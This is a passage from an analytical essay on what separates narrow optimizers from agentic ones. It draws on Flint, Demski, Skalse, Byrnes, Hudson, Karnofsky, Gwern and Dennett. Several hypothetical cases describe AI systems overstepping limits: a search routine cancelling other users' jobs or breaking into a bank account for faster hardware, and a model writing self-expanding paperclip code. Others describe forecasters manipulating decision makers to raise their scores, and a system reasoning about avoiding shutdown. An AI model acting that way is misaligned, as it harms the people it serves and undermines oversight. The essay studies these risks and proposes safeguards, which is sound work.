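Flipping one bit in the square-root program changes the 2 it subtracts to a 3, so the program finds the square root of three instead. Flint thinks such changes of target may point to something like the concept of an agent. But the program and the robot are both easy to retarget, and both have an obvious division between optimizer and object. An agent that could repair or rewrite itself would be less dualistic, because it would be part of its own object.

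Only robustness clearly separates the program from the robot, and it comes in degrees. If a barrier stops a ball from rolling down a valley, a robot can lift the ball over it. Flint describes a continuous range of systems between the ball alone and the ball with a capable robot. There is no point on this range at which the criterion becomes agentic. Slepnev's proof-searching agent has an agentic criterion, yet corrupting a few of its stored proofs could make it choose the wrong box.

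Flint would rather drop the word "optimizer" than decide what it applies to. A person working to earn money needs a liver, but asking whether the liver is an optimizer is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. The question "is X an optimizer?" may not always have an answer.

A reviewer commenting below Flint's essay argues that this leaves out learning, the most important part of agency. An agent can steer any of a class of universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, the reviewer says, we would have to put pandemics and runaway global warming in the same category as dangerous AI, because bacteria "optimize" for infection and a warming climate for higher temperatures. The criticism is fair about agents, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that a running solver is a physical system with a target.

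### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimization into *selection*, which means trying many options and keeping the best, and *control*, which means steering along the one path actually taken.

Simulated annealing is Demski's standard example of selection. To make an exam timetable this way, a program moves an exam, scores the new timetable and decides whether to keep the change. Early on, it sometimes accepts a worse timetable to avoid getting stuck. It can try millions of timetables, and only the last one matters.

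A heat-seeking missile is a controller. It has sensors and fins, it flies once, and each adjustment changes what it can still do. *Control vs Selection* (2024) describes a hypothetical selection version, a device that can teleport someone to any point in space and back until they find the target.

A timetabling program's optimization is easier to measure than a guided missile's. LessWrong's reference entry *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, measures optimization by how unlikely such a good result would be without it. If one random timetable in a million scores as well as the one the program found, the program achieved $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 19.9$ bits of optimization. For the missile, the number of bits depends on what we assume it would have done without guidance, such as flying straight or moving its fins at random.

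A chess program does both selection and control. Each move in a real game counts and the program can't take it back, so playing the game is control. To choose a move, it searches through many possible continuations, which is selection. Demski considers search inside a controller the best known way to build very powerful controllers. Controllers can also be nested inside a search, as when engineers design a robot's controller by training its neural network in a physics simulation. A sophisticated search also involves control, because it can't get back the computing time it uses to examine each option.

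Demski tries several ways of drawing the line and finds a problem with each.

- *Perfect feedback.* Annealing gets an exact score for every option, while a missile learns how well it did when it's too late. But much of modern machine learning searches with noisy scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.
- *Effects on later choices.* Looking at one timetable doesn't change how good the next one is, whereas a missile's turn affects all its later turns. A row of slot machines with unknown odds is an awkward case. Playing one leaves the others as they were, but the player keeps every win and loss, so Demski counts it as control.
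- *Whether only the final result matters.* This works best. A selection process can produce millions of bad candidates at no cost, while a controller has to do acceptably all along. But evolution is a selection process in Demski's sense, and it looks more like something that has to do well as it goes.

People can analyse both selection and control from the inside, by what happens within the process, or from the outside, by how well the process does in its surroundings. This is a problem for another possible distinction, which ties selection to the inside view and control to the outside view. People judge a trained neural network from the outside when they ask how it will do on new data, and they analyse a controller from the inside when they look for its beliefs, goals and plans. A chess program is worth analysing both ways. Demski therefore suggests that the distinction may be between kinds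 of analysis instead of kinds of object, but admits to still being somewhat confused about it.

This suggestion is the best support for the idea that narrowness depends on how we look at a machine, but it doesn't carry over directly. In a comment on Skalse's post, Demski says the two posts are probably making the same distinction, and Skalse's steering optimizers do resemble controllers. But a thermostat controls a room without ranking any options, so it has neither a narrow nor an agentic criterion. Demski also treats a search whose scores depend on the choices it makes while searching as a strange case from decision theory, and sets it aside. The school whose head forecasts the teacher's choice closely resembles that case, so selection and control leave out the feature that makes a criterion agentic.

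*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) distinguishes searching the world itself from searching a representation of it. This distinction doesn't separate the two criteria either. Searching a representation feels more powerful and more like what an agent does, but a timetabling program also does it.

### Where the threshold might lie

The question in *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* was whether there is an accepted threshold or whether the difference depends on the observer. The reply treats the difference as a matter of degree. A system is more of an optimizer the more reliably it reaches the same target from different starting points and past different obstacles. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, always tries to win. A raw language model will do something completely different if the prompt changes, so it is less of an optimizer,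 however intelligent it is. This measure is the same as Flint's robustness, and AlphaGo ranks high on it even though a Go program, like Deep Blue, can have a narrow criterion.

*Optimization* gives the observer a larger role and calls optimization a viewpoint that we take on a process. Anyone playing Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will find it much easier to predict that it will win than to predict its next move. For a ball rolling down a complicated mountain, the local slope is a good guide to where it goes next, but the assumption that it is heading for the bottom fails if it gets stuck in a pit. So whether the viewpoint helps us make predictions depends on the process.

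*Defining optimization*, a wiki page on agent foundations, says one difficulty for any formal definition is that someone can always claim a system was optimizing for exactly what it did. The page accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimizer and treats agents as a more interesting class of optimizer.

*Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) distinguishes two sources of good behaviour, selection and prediction. A population of bacteria becomes resistant to an antibiotic because the non-resistant ones die, whereas a hacker breaks into a secure system by predicting what will work. Behaviour that comes from selection tends to fail in new conditions, and its results need not be intended. The post says that the distinction is not a perfect binary and that every predictive optimizer came out of a selective process. Commenters disagreed about whether gradient descent counts as selection,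 since it has no population of candidates to choose from.

The most exact proposal uses a theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains it with headphones. Ear plugs reduce noise without any information about it, while noise-cancelling headphones listen to the incoming sound and produce its inverse. Let $X$ be the initial state of the environment and $A$ the action that a system takes. Then the reduction in entropy, $\Delta H$, satisfies

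$$\Delta H \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A),$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the largest reduction that any policy could achieve without information about $X$, over all possible starting distributions, and $I(X;A)$ is the number of bits of information that the action carries about the initial state. A system that beats every blind policy must be using information about its environment.

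The post illustrates this with a game. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five bits at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the output is 00000; otherwise, it is the computer's string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible.

| What the player sees | Entropy of the output, in bits |
|---|---|
| nothing | 4.94 |
| the first bit | 4.85 |
| the whole string | 0 |

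In this game, a blind player can merge only one other string with 00000, which removes at most one bit of entropy, whatever the starting distribution. A player who reduces the entropy from five bits to zero must therefore use at least four bits of information about the computer's string.

The theorem has limits as a threshold for agents. Suppose a woman has to go out every day and always takes an umbrella when it rains. She is using information about the weather, but a man who stays at home every day has an equally predictable outcome without looking out of the window. This makes the blind baseline so high that the theorem implies nothing about her. The theorem also requires information only about the environment, not about how the system itself chooses, so noise-cancelling headphones can pass this test without having a description of themselves.

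### A leaky machine with an exact criterion

Isolation can be a matter of degree even though the difference between the criteria is sharp. Suppose a school runs its timetabling program on an old laptop for ten minutes. On a hot day the processor slows down, so the program tries fewer timetables and may return a worse one. The weather can therefore affect the answer, but it doesn't affect the ranking, because each timetable has the same number of clashes in any weather. The school could isolate the laptop further by cooling it, disconnecting it from the network or locking it in a cupboard, but none of these steps would change the program's criterion.

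The reverse also holds. Sealing a machine in a box wouldn't turn an agentic criterion into a narrow one.

The physical view is still right that a formula on paper doesn't determine what a machine does. Suppose a fault makes the scoring routine return the number of clashes it has counted so far whenever it takes too long. Timetables that are slow to check then get better scores than they should, so the ranking depends partly on how the laptop behaves. The designers still believe that the program counts clashes. To find out which criterion the machine uses, someone has to examine or test it, for instance with a causal test of whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects.

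## The view that narrow optimizers become agentic as they get stronger

Skalse wrote *Two senses of “optimizer”* partly to answer arguments that a powerful enough problem-solver would unexpectedly start steering the world. Skalse had seen no good argument for this and couldn't think of one. Commenters and other writers have since described four routes by which a narrow optimizer might give way to an agentic one. Someone could give it a problem about the world it runs in, it could look for ways to speed itself up, a training process could change it, or people could replace it with an agent because agents are more useful. Strength plays some part in all four, but this doesn't show whether it is enough by itself.

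### Problems that describe the world

In a comment, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah imagined encoding the dynamics of the world as logical conditions and giving them to an extremely powerful solver. The solver's power doesn't change what its criterion is about, just as it doesn't in a brute-force search for timetables.

In the school example, the head forecasts the teacher's timetable by running an equivalent program. The solver returns timetable A if the formula treats the forecast as a fixed fact, but timetable B if the formula includes the condition that the forecast always matches the draft. The criterion is agentic in the second case because a person added that one condition.

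People have a reason to write conditions like that. Another commenter imagines asking for a cure for cancer and getting one that lowers the patient's IQ by 50 points, or is extremely painful or expensive. A more useful system would take these things into account, and the more of the world it modelled, the more likely it would be to model itself. It could then predict that it would cure nobody if people turned it off five minutes before it found the cure. But this gives the system a reason to stay on only if its criterion is how many people get cured. If its criterion is whether a molecule meets a list of requirements about price, pain and side effects, turning the system off doesn't change how well any molecule meets them.

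Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a system asked for plans could become an agent even if no one mentions agency. The best plan for a goal makes good use of the resources available to the person asking, and the AI is one of those resources. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this without saying so, either as a side effect of complicated steps or by having people consult the AI constantly and always follow its recommendations.

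A commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create agents to continue the task, since that would violate the instruction to stop. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. The commenter replied that Google Maps, when asked for directions to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give directions to Timbuktu. Both have a point, because they have different sets of possible outputs in mind. A route-finder can only output routes, so it can't suggest creating an agent, however powerful it becomes. A system that can output any plan could output one that involves creating an agent, but its own criterion would stay the same and someone would still have to carry out the plan.

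### Searches that speed themselves up

A powerful optimizer might look for a better program to do its own work. One of Skalse's commenters describes how this could go wrong if the optimizer predicts which program would produce the answer soonest and then runs it. That program might make the computer's circuits emit radio signals, use them to reach a nearby wireless router, break into a bank account, and order faster hardware for someone to plug in. It would then finish sooner than a program that simply started calculating.

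A much smaller version could happen in a school office. Suppose the timetabling program can choose between two search routines that both take 60 billion steps. The first takes 20 minutes because other people are using the same server. The second starts by sending a command that cancels everyone else's jobs, and finishes in 10 minutes. The second routine is twice as good if measured by time, but very slightly worse if measured by steps, because sending the command adds a few.

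The same commenter accepted the remedy this suggests, which is to judge programs by a fixed function that estimates their running time, as computer scientists do when they study the complexity of algorithms, instead of measuring it. The estimate depends only on the program, so the criterion stays narrow. But the estimate can be wrong for real hardware, and engineers usually care about actual running time.

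Skalse added that a very intelligent system can contain a search component that is not very intelligent and has no access to the system's world model. The commenter thought such a component might still build its own world model by using the hardware as an improvised sensor. This seems unlikely for a timetabling routine, but it is hard to rule out for a search over all possible programs.

An optimizer that went wrong in this way would have an odd sort of agency. It would change the world to get its answer sooner, but not to get the answer used. For example, the school's program would cancel the other jobs but wouldn't try to persuade the head to approve its timetable.

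### Training that changes the optimizer

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, agreed with Skalse that a narrow optimizer won't generally rewrite itself into an agentic one. But he thought the old discussions had overlooked a simpler possibility, that a training procedure such as gradient descent can make the change from outside. He expected many cases in which training produces a narrow optimizer early on and an agentic one later.

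This is plausible, but it would happen because of the task, not because the optimizer had become too strong to stay narrow. Gradient descent changes a network's parameters to improve its score, so if the task rewards steering, it may find parameters that steer. Another commenter pointed to evolution, which after a very long time produced creatures that went to the moon. Skalse replied that evolution selects organisms for how well they steer their surroundings, so it can't show what happens when a process selects only for solving formal problems.

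Training can also change a system's criterion while keeping it narrow. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in records of human games, then played against itself and learned to win. It became far stronger, and its measure of success changed from matching human moves to beating an opponent, but both measures concern only what happens on the board.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

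Forecasting is a good place to see what training has to reward. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability $p$ that some event will happen, and people react to it in such a way that the event then happens with probability

$$f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.$$

A forecast of 0.5 is a *fixed point*, because $f(0.5) = 0.5$. It is the only forecast that is correct once everyone has read it.

Now score the forecaster by squared error, counting the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected error is

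$$(p - f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1 - f(p)).$$

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. For the self-consistent forecast, the first term is zero and the second is 0.25, its maximum. If the forecaster says 1, the event happens with probability 0.9. The forecast is then off by 0.1, which raises the first term to 0.01, but the event is so much more predictable that the second term falls to 0.09.

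| Forecast | Probability of the event | Expected error if the forecast's effects count | Expected error if the probability stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The honest forecast gets the best score if the forecaster treats the probability as given, but the worst if the forecast's effects on that probability count. The scoring rule and the forecaster's skill are the same in both columns.

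A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster who can't influence the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any such rule, there are situations where some other forecast scores better than the only fixed point. It also shows that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

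The distortion is smaller when the forecast has less influence. Suppose the event happens with probability $0.48 + 0.2p$, so the fixed point is 0.6. The best-scoring forecast is then about 0.633, and the event happens with probability 0.607. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for squared error and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by at most the slope of $f$ times the forecast's distance from 0.5. Here that limit is 0.2 × 0.133, or about 0.027, which equals the forecast's actual error.

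With two outcomes, a better scoring rule can in principle fix this. If there is a known limit on how steeply the outcome responds to the forecast, some rule makes the best-scoring forecast as accurate as anyone wants. But any such rule must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. For example, a human forecaster might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 but only a few cents near 1/2. With three outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

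Training works much better if the trainer holds the outcome's probability fixed, moves the forecast towards it, and then repeats the process with the new probability, rather than choosing the forecast and its effects together. In the first example, a forecaster who starts at 0.9 moves to 0.82, then 0.756, then about 0.705, and approaches 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such methods, including repeated gradient descent, lead to fixed points under suitable conditions.

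Such a forecaster is narrow but may still do harm. In the example of a newspaper that predicts bank runs, the fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 percent. The formula implies that a forecaster that repeatedly corrects itself ends up at 10 percent if it starts below 60 and at 90 percent if it starts above. It could therefore settle on 90 percent, the forecast that nearly always ruins the bank, without having preferred it. Squared error wouldn't help an agentic forecaster choose between 10 and 90 percent either, since both give an expected error of 0.09.

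*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a forecaster could come to exploit the effects of its forecasts, each of which involves something beyond predictive skill. The model might search over possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score. Some other selection pressure, such as competition between companies, might favour models that do this. A model trained only on historical data might generalize badly in a setting where it detects that it has influence. Finally, developers might stop using gradient-based training.

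Asking the forecaster what would happen under each available action, and then choosing one, creates another incentive to mislead. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, a good outcome has probability 0.5 under one action and 0.25 under another. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. If it reports honestly, the decision maker picks the better action and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it reports a probability of only 0.2 for the better action, the decision maker picks the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

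Hudson's remedy is to ask two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the other's. Neither forecaster then gains by pushing the decision maker towards a predictable action, because doing so raises both scores equally. The method does not limit how capable the forecasters can be. In a toy environment, training on the difference in scores removed manipulation that the models had already learned.

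### Byrnes's predictor

In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a predictor trained only for accuracy might start choosing predictions for their effects. He considered a system that learns by filling in hidden parts of data files. At some point people put it in an "interactive environment", where its later inputs depend on its earlier outputs.

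In his example, researchers ask the system to complete a sentence that names a promising material for solar cells, then give it journal articles about the material it names. The system's two candidates are the minerals pyrite and hematite.

1. To predict well, the system has to look ahead. Whether "I bought" continues with "a" or "an" depends on the word after that.
2. It therefore imagines several ways the whole text might go on and picks the one that hangs together best.
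3. It has learned that if it answers "pyrite", articles about pyrite will follow. Suppose that these articles tend to be strange and implausible, while articles about hematite are clear.
4. The continuation with hematite hangs together better, so the system answers "hematite".

It has now chosen an answer partly because of what the answer will cause. Nobody gave it a goal beyond prediction.

A commenter found a mistake in the third and fourth steps. If the answer "pyrite" reliably leads to an article about pyrite, a consistent predictor should expect a strange article, rather than lower its estimate of "pyrite" because strange articles are rare in general. Byrnes accepted this, but thought a practical system that judges a few possible continuations by rough heuristics might make the mistake anyway.

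The commenter also objected that gradient descent moves a model towards the data it was trained on. It discourages an odd output that is a bad prediction, even if that output would make later text easier to predict. By this argument, the model should approach a fixed point, but nothing in training steers it towards the one where prediction is easiest.

Byrnes was more optimistic in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021). He stressed that most predictive systems learn by guessing things that have already happened. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, learned to guess the next word in texts that people had usually written years before. Its guesses couldn't change those words, so training didn't reward it for trying to. He now regarded the pyrite problem as one reasoning error among many and expected a learning system to correct it in time.

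He also described a way for a predictor's effects on the world to affect its training. Suppose people secretly watch a system's predictions of share prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Its predictions of rises keep coming true and its predictions of falls often fail, so it gradually stops predicting falls. It ends up making self-fulfilling forecasts without ever comparing the effects of its predictions. Byrnes suggested telling the system what people do with its predictions, so that it can learn why prices really rise.

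In the comments, Hubinger questioned whether the lack of a reward for manipulation is enough to prevent it, since training might find a model that tries to affect the world just because that model is simple, even if affecting the world doesn't improve its score. Byrnes replied that guessing hidden data doesn't require planning in the real world, so a model without that ability ought to be simpler. Hubinger thought planning might add little complexity to the abilities a good predictor already needs, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies. Neither of them had a way to settle this. If Hubinger is right, a predictor's strength matters more here than elsewhere, because stronger predictors would already have more of the abilities that planning requires.

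### Tools and the market for agents

The last route involves customers. Its history begins in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for the opposite view. He was explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He complained, among other things, that it neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

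Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. Users who don't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. He described tools and agents as both starting with the same step, which is to calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, whereas the agent carries out the action. He argued that in nearly all software, programmers can separate the two steps and choose the version that only reports. He thought this should be our default picture of a very capable AI too.

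He had answers to the obvious worries. A tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds, and the result would be another tool. If it needed more data, it could report this and leave the collecting to people. Someone who built an agent in a rush for power would be ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore safety theory as well.

Much of this was sensible, especially the point about trying things out before giving a machine control. But Karnofsky divides systems by what happens to their answers, which doesn't match a division by criterion. A program that counts clashes and automatically publishes the best timetable would be an agent in his sense, even though its criterion is narrow. A program with an agentic criterion could also be a tool in his sense, if it works out how a head with a copy of its code will respond but only prints its recommendation.

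Yudkowsky pointed out in reply that the reporting step can also hide a problem. Somebody has to specify what a good explanation is. If a program chooses its explanation by predicting what the user will believe after reading it, the program is already acting on the user.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons, one of which is economic. If half the time a trading system takes is spent waiting for a person to approve each trade, better software can at most double its speed. The person may eventually make the results worse as well. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

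Gwern's other reason is that agency improves intelligence. A system can get better results by choosing which data to learn from, which parts of an input to examine and how long to work on a problem. He also offers a short proof: an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool does, and sometimes more. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

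The economic argument is the better of the two for this question. Most of Gwern's examples show that good optimizers make many choices while they work, but those choices can all serve a narrow criterion. For example, a program can choose which part of a photograph to examine purely to label the photograph correctly. His proof shows that some agent does at least as well as any tool, but not that a tool will turn into that agent.

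He is right, though, that tools used at a large scale affect what they measure. Google Maps gives directions to so many drivers that its advice changes the traffic, and giving each driver the best route can slow everyone down. A route's score then depends on what the program tells other people, much as in the forecasting example. If a company judged its route-finder by measured journey times across a whole city, the criterion would be about the program's own effects on traffic.

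In 2023, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* asked readers which side had been right. One reader credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing systems like ChatGPT, which answered questions and left people to act on the answers, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because people were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) gives the commercial explanation that AI companies want agents because their users want them.

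By December 2026, Gwern's prediction that the market would favour agents has largely come true. The leading companies' models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The same models also answer questions, so the tools Karnofsky described still exist. The commercial success of agents doesn't settle whether agency is the source of the models' intelligence. One reply to Gwern is that most of the intelligence comes from training a large model to predict fixed data, and that agents are a use people make of that model. On that account, agents exist because engineers built them around a predictor, which didn't need to become an agent itself.

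### "Optimality is the tiger"

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) argues that any system good enough at finding answers is already dangerous, and that agents are only the usual way such a system does damage. The routes above all rest on the assumption that the danger comes from agents.

The post tells a story about a language model that appears safe. It has no wants, no memory between answers and no knowledge of the computer it runs on, and it can think coherently for the equivalent of about ten seconds. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts a language model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

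In the story's official ending, the user reads the program and doesn't run it. The post then considers what might happen if he did. The program could crash or place some annoying orders. Or one copy of the model could detect that the copies are badly coordinated and write code to fix that. Later copies could improve that code further, until there is a large system devoted to paperclips. This could happen without the model wanting it, because the model had learned to give good answers, and a program that pursues the goal by itself is a very good answer.

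If the user forbade the model from calling itself, it could suggest calling another model. If the user asked only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the model might help them invent self-copying machines, which would be dangerous even under the user's control.

One objection in the comments was that the process of optimizing is dangerous, but most extremely optimized outputs are harmless. For example, measuring the length of a piece of wood to the nearest atom might take dangerous abilities, but the result would be a number on paper.

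The author agreed that the number is harmless, but for a different reason, which is that the output can only be a number. Newton's method for solving equations is safe for the same reason. But if the output can be any program that would carry out the measurement, the best one could be disastrous. A baseball optimized hard enough for speed would destroy everything around it. The critic partly accepted this view. Human life depends on many conditions, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, staying within narrow limits, and pushing any one thing to an extreme is likely to push others outside them.

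Breadth matters more in the exchange than the title suggests. A timetabling program can only return an assignment of exams to periods. The language model in the story can return any text, including working code, and someone has asked it a question about the real world. The model also needs a user who will run the code.

The post makes a persuasive case that a system can produce an agent without becoming agentic itself. The model still ranks its answers as it did before, but the program it wrote has its own goal. This distinction may matter little to someone worried about paperclips, but it affects where to put the safeguards. Checking the model's output before running it would have prevented what happens in the story, whereas checking the model for hidden goals would have found nothing.

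### What power needs

None of the four routes works through power alone. Shah's solver needs someone to write a formula about the world, and Hubinger's trained agent needs a process that rewards steering or happens to find it. Gwern's agents need customers and engineers. The self-improving search comes closest. Once its criterion includes measured time and it can run any program, greater power may be enough for it to find a shortcut through the outside world, but someone still had to choose measured time over an estimate. Hubinger's point about simplicity would be an exception if good prediction automatically brings planning with it, which nobody in that exchange established.

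This is not very reassuring, because people are more likely to supply the missing cause as systems get stronger. People have no reason to give a weak solver a formula for the whole economy, or to let a poor planner spend money. Writing the formula would become worthwhile if a solver could handle it.

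## The view that agents must be built from narrow optimizers

A single machine may also contain both kinds of optimization. The LessWrong reply that defined them argues that an agent can't be made entirely of agentic parts, so anyone who builds one has to put something narrower inside it.

### The regress argument

The reply gives the argument in one sentence. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

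1. An agentic function chooses its output by working out which output would lead to the best outcome of a system that contains the function.
2. In a sufficiently complex world, working this out takes several steps, and each step is the job of some further function.
3. Suppose that all these functions are agentic, and so are all the functions they rely on.
4. Then each of them has an agentic question of its own to answer first, and so does every function below it, without end.
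5. But an agent that ever acts must get its answer after a finite number of steps.
6. So some of the functions are not agentic.
7. Those functions answer domain-limited questions, whose criteria concern only their own answers.

Suppose an agent is comparing two timetables for a school and has to add up the clashes in each. If its adding routine were agentic, it would try to return whichever total would have the best consequences for the school. To do that, it would have to predict what the head teacher would do after seeing each possible total. Those predictions would also involve adding, and each addition would require more predictions, so the agent would never get a total. Even if it did, the total might be wrong, because the number with the best consequences need not be the number of clashes.

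The argument depends mainly on step 2. If a machine could answer an agentic question in a single step, the chain could stop there with every function in it agentic. But that machine would have to take in a whole world, including itself, and produce the best output without adding, comparing or looking up anything on the way, and no computer works that way. Even in the toy universe that Demski and Garrabrant describe, where the only payoffs are $5 and $10, the agent has to search through proofs.

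Step 1 also assumes more than the definition of an agentic optimizer, which specifies a function's goal but not how the function achieves it. Evolution or training might produce a fixed rule whose outputs happen to be the best ones for a world that contains the rule. Applying such a rule wouldn't involve asking a question, so the regress wouldn't start. The argument therefore covers only agents that work out their answers when they need them.

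Slepnev's proof-searching agent is one of these. Its question is about a world that contains it, but most of its work consists of checking whether a string of symbols is a valid proof. That depends only on the string and the rules of logic, and not on how much money the agent would get. (An agent that tried to predict its own copy by running it would face a different regress, which Slepnev's agent avoids by proving things about the copy instead.)

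### Steps that rank nothing

Step 7 doesn't follow from step 6. A narrow optimizer ranks options, but many steps in a computation don't rank anything. For example, multiplying two numbers or fetching a room list from memory involves neither agency nor optimization. The regress is consistent with an agent built entirely from steps like these.

*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, a speculative account of how training might produce an agent, starts from this sort of step. A program that plays platform games begins with fixed reactions, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. If jump height varies between levels, the program can measure it at the start of each level and adjust its reactions by a known formula. It needs an internal search only when its abilities combine in too many ways for it to store a reaction for each one. For example, a level might have vases the character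 mustn't break and spikes on the ceiling, while one button makes the character both jump and shoot.

This suggests the extra premise that step 7 needs, which is that some of an agent's smaller questions have too many possible answers for a table or a formula to handle. Choosing among the $18^{81}$ assignments in the exam benchmark is one such question. The premise is very plausible for the real world, but it is a claim about how hard the problems are, and the regress doesn't establish it.

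There are two easy but unsatisfying ways to defend step 7 without the extra premise. The first is to say that every function maximizes a score that is 1 for the output it actually gives and 0 for any other. This makes multiplication an optimizer, but only because it makes every function an optimizer. The second is to point out that an agent that compares two plans by their scores has to pick the larger of two numbers, which already counts as ranking options by their own features. That is true, but an optimizer this small is far simpler than Deep Blue.

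### Ryle's regress of planning

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) used a similar regress against the popular theory that an act is intelligent only if the person first thinks intelligently about what to do. He argued that thinking is also something people do well or badly, so intelligent thinking would require earlier intelligent thinking, and nobody could ever begin.

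In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argues that the theory needs additional intelligence both to choose a rule and to apply it. A man about to rescue someone from drowning has to think of a relevant principle rather than a cooking recipe, and recognizing which is relevant takes some intelligence. Applying the rule takes intelligence too, since a soldier can accept everything Clausewitz wrote about strategy and still be a bad general.

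Adding more rules doesn't help. In an example Ryle takes from Lewis Carroll, a pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds a statement that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too and still can't see that the conclusion follows. However many such statements the teacher adds, the pupil still has to draw the conclusion.

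Ryle concludes that intelligence lies in how someone does a thing: "What distinguishes sensible from silly operations is not their parentage but their procedure". In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) also finds the argument in Schopenhauer and concludes, more modestly, that people must be able to use at least some skills without instructions to guide them.

This is close to step 6, but it doesn't lead to a theory of parts. In Ryle's regress, each intelligent act would require an earlier one, and he ends the regress by denying that there has to be an earlier act. A person who cooks intelligently is doing one thing in a certain way, and in this argument Ryle doesn't address whether that thing has narrow optimizers inside it.

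Another remark in the same book is more useful for step 7. A well-regulated clock keeps good time, but nobody calls it intelligent, because it only satisfies a standard. An intelligent person also applies standards, for instance by noticing and correcting mistakes. Similarly, a table of stored answers can satisfy a criterion perfectly, but a narrow optimizer has to use the criterion to find its answer.

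### Dennett's inner workers

Daniel Dennett's version does have parts. It answers the homunculus problem, which arises when we explain how people see or understand things by imagining a little man in the brain who does it for them. The little man would then need an even smaller man in his own brain.

Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, quotes the solution he had published thirty years earlier. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English divides the job among several inner workers, such as one that remembers and one that evaluates. The programmer then divides each worker's job among less clever workers. The workers at the bottom only have to add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, and a machine can replace them. The regress ends because each level needs less intelligence than the one above.

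However, workers could become steadily stupider for many levels without becoming less agentic, because how clever an optimizer is doesn't determine whether it is agentic. Deep Blue plays chess very well with a narrow criterion, while the dozen-line agent in the $5 and $10 example is very simple but has an agentic criterion.

In 2008, Dennett wrote that he had stopped a similar regress at least one step too early. A computer's circuits get electricity whatever they do, so they have no need to care about anything. Neurons, he now thought, compete for energy, raw materials and influence over other neurons. They are no more conscious than yeast cells, but they are "highly competent agents" in a struggle to survive. This undermines the idea that each level down must be less like an agent than the level above. It doesn't refute the regress argument, because a neuron can compete for resources without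 working out what would happen in a world that contains it.

Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, argues against the rule that the parts of a mind must have different and simpler abilities than the whole. Nobody applies such a rule elsewhere in science. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and this is a good explanation even though it doesn't explain vibration itself. Psychologists have likewise used the same mathematical model of learning by prediction for whole animals and for groups of neurons.

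Figdor's objection does not affect step 6, because the regress argument rules out only an endless chain of agentic functions. A school board can contain committees that contain subcommittees, all of which choose their proposals by considering how the others will react. But when they vote, someone still has to count the hands, which is a narrow task.

The tidy division of labour may be the weaker part of Dennett's picture. *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia* (Dennett, 1989) compares it to a university where provosts direct deans, deans direct heads of department, and so on down to teaching assistants. Evolution tends to use whatever is available rather than plan like this. Artificial neural networks can be just as untidy. One unit might be active whenever the subject is dogs, yet the network will recognize dogs almost as well with that unit disabled. But the network stops working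 if someone disables the units that look like noise and keeps only those that seem to have a meaning.

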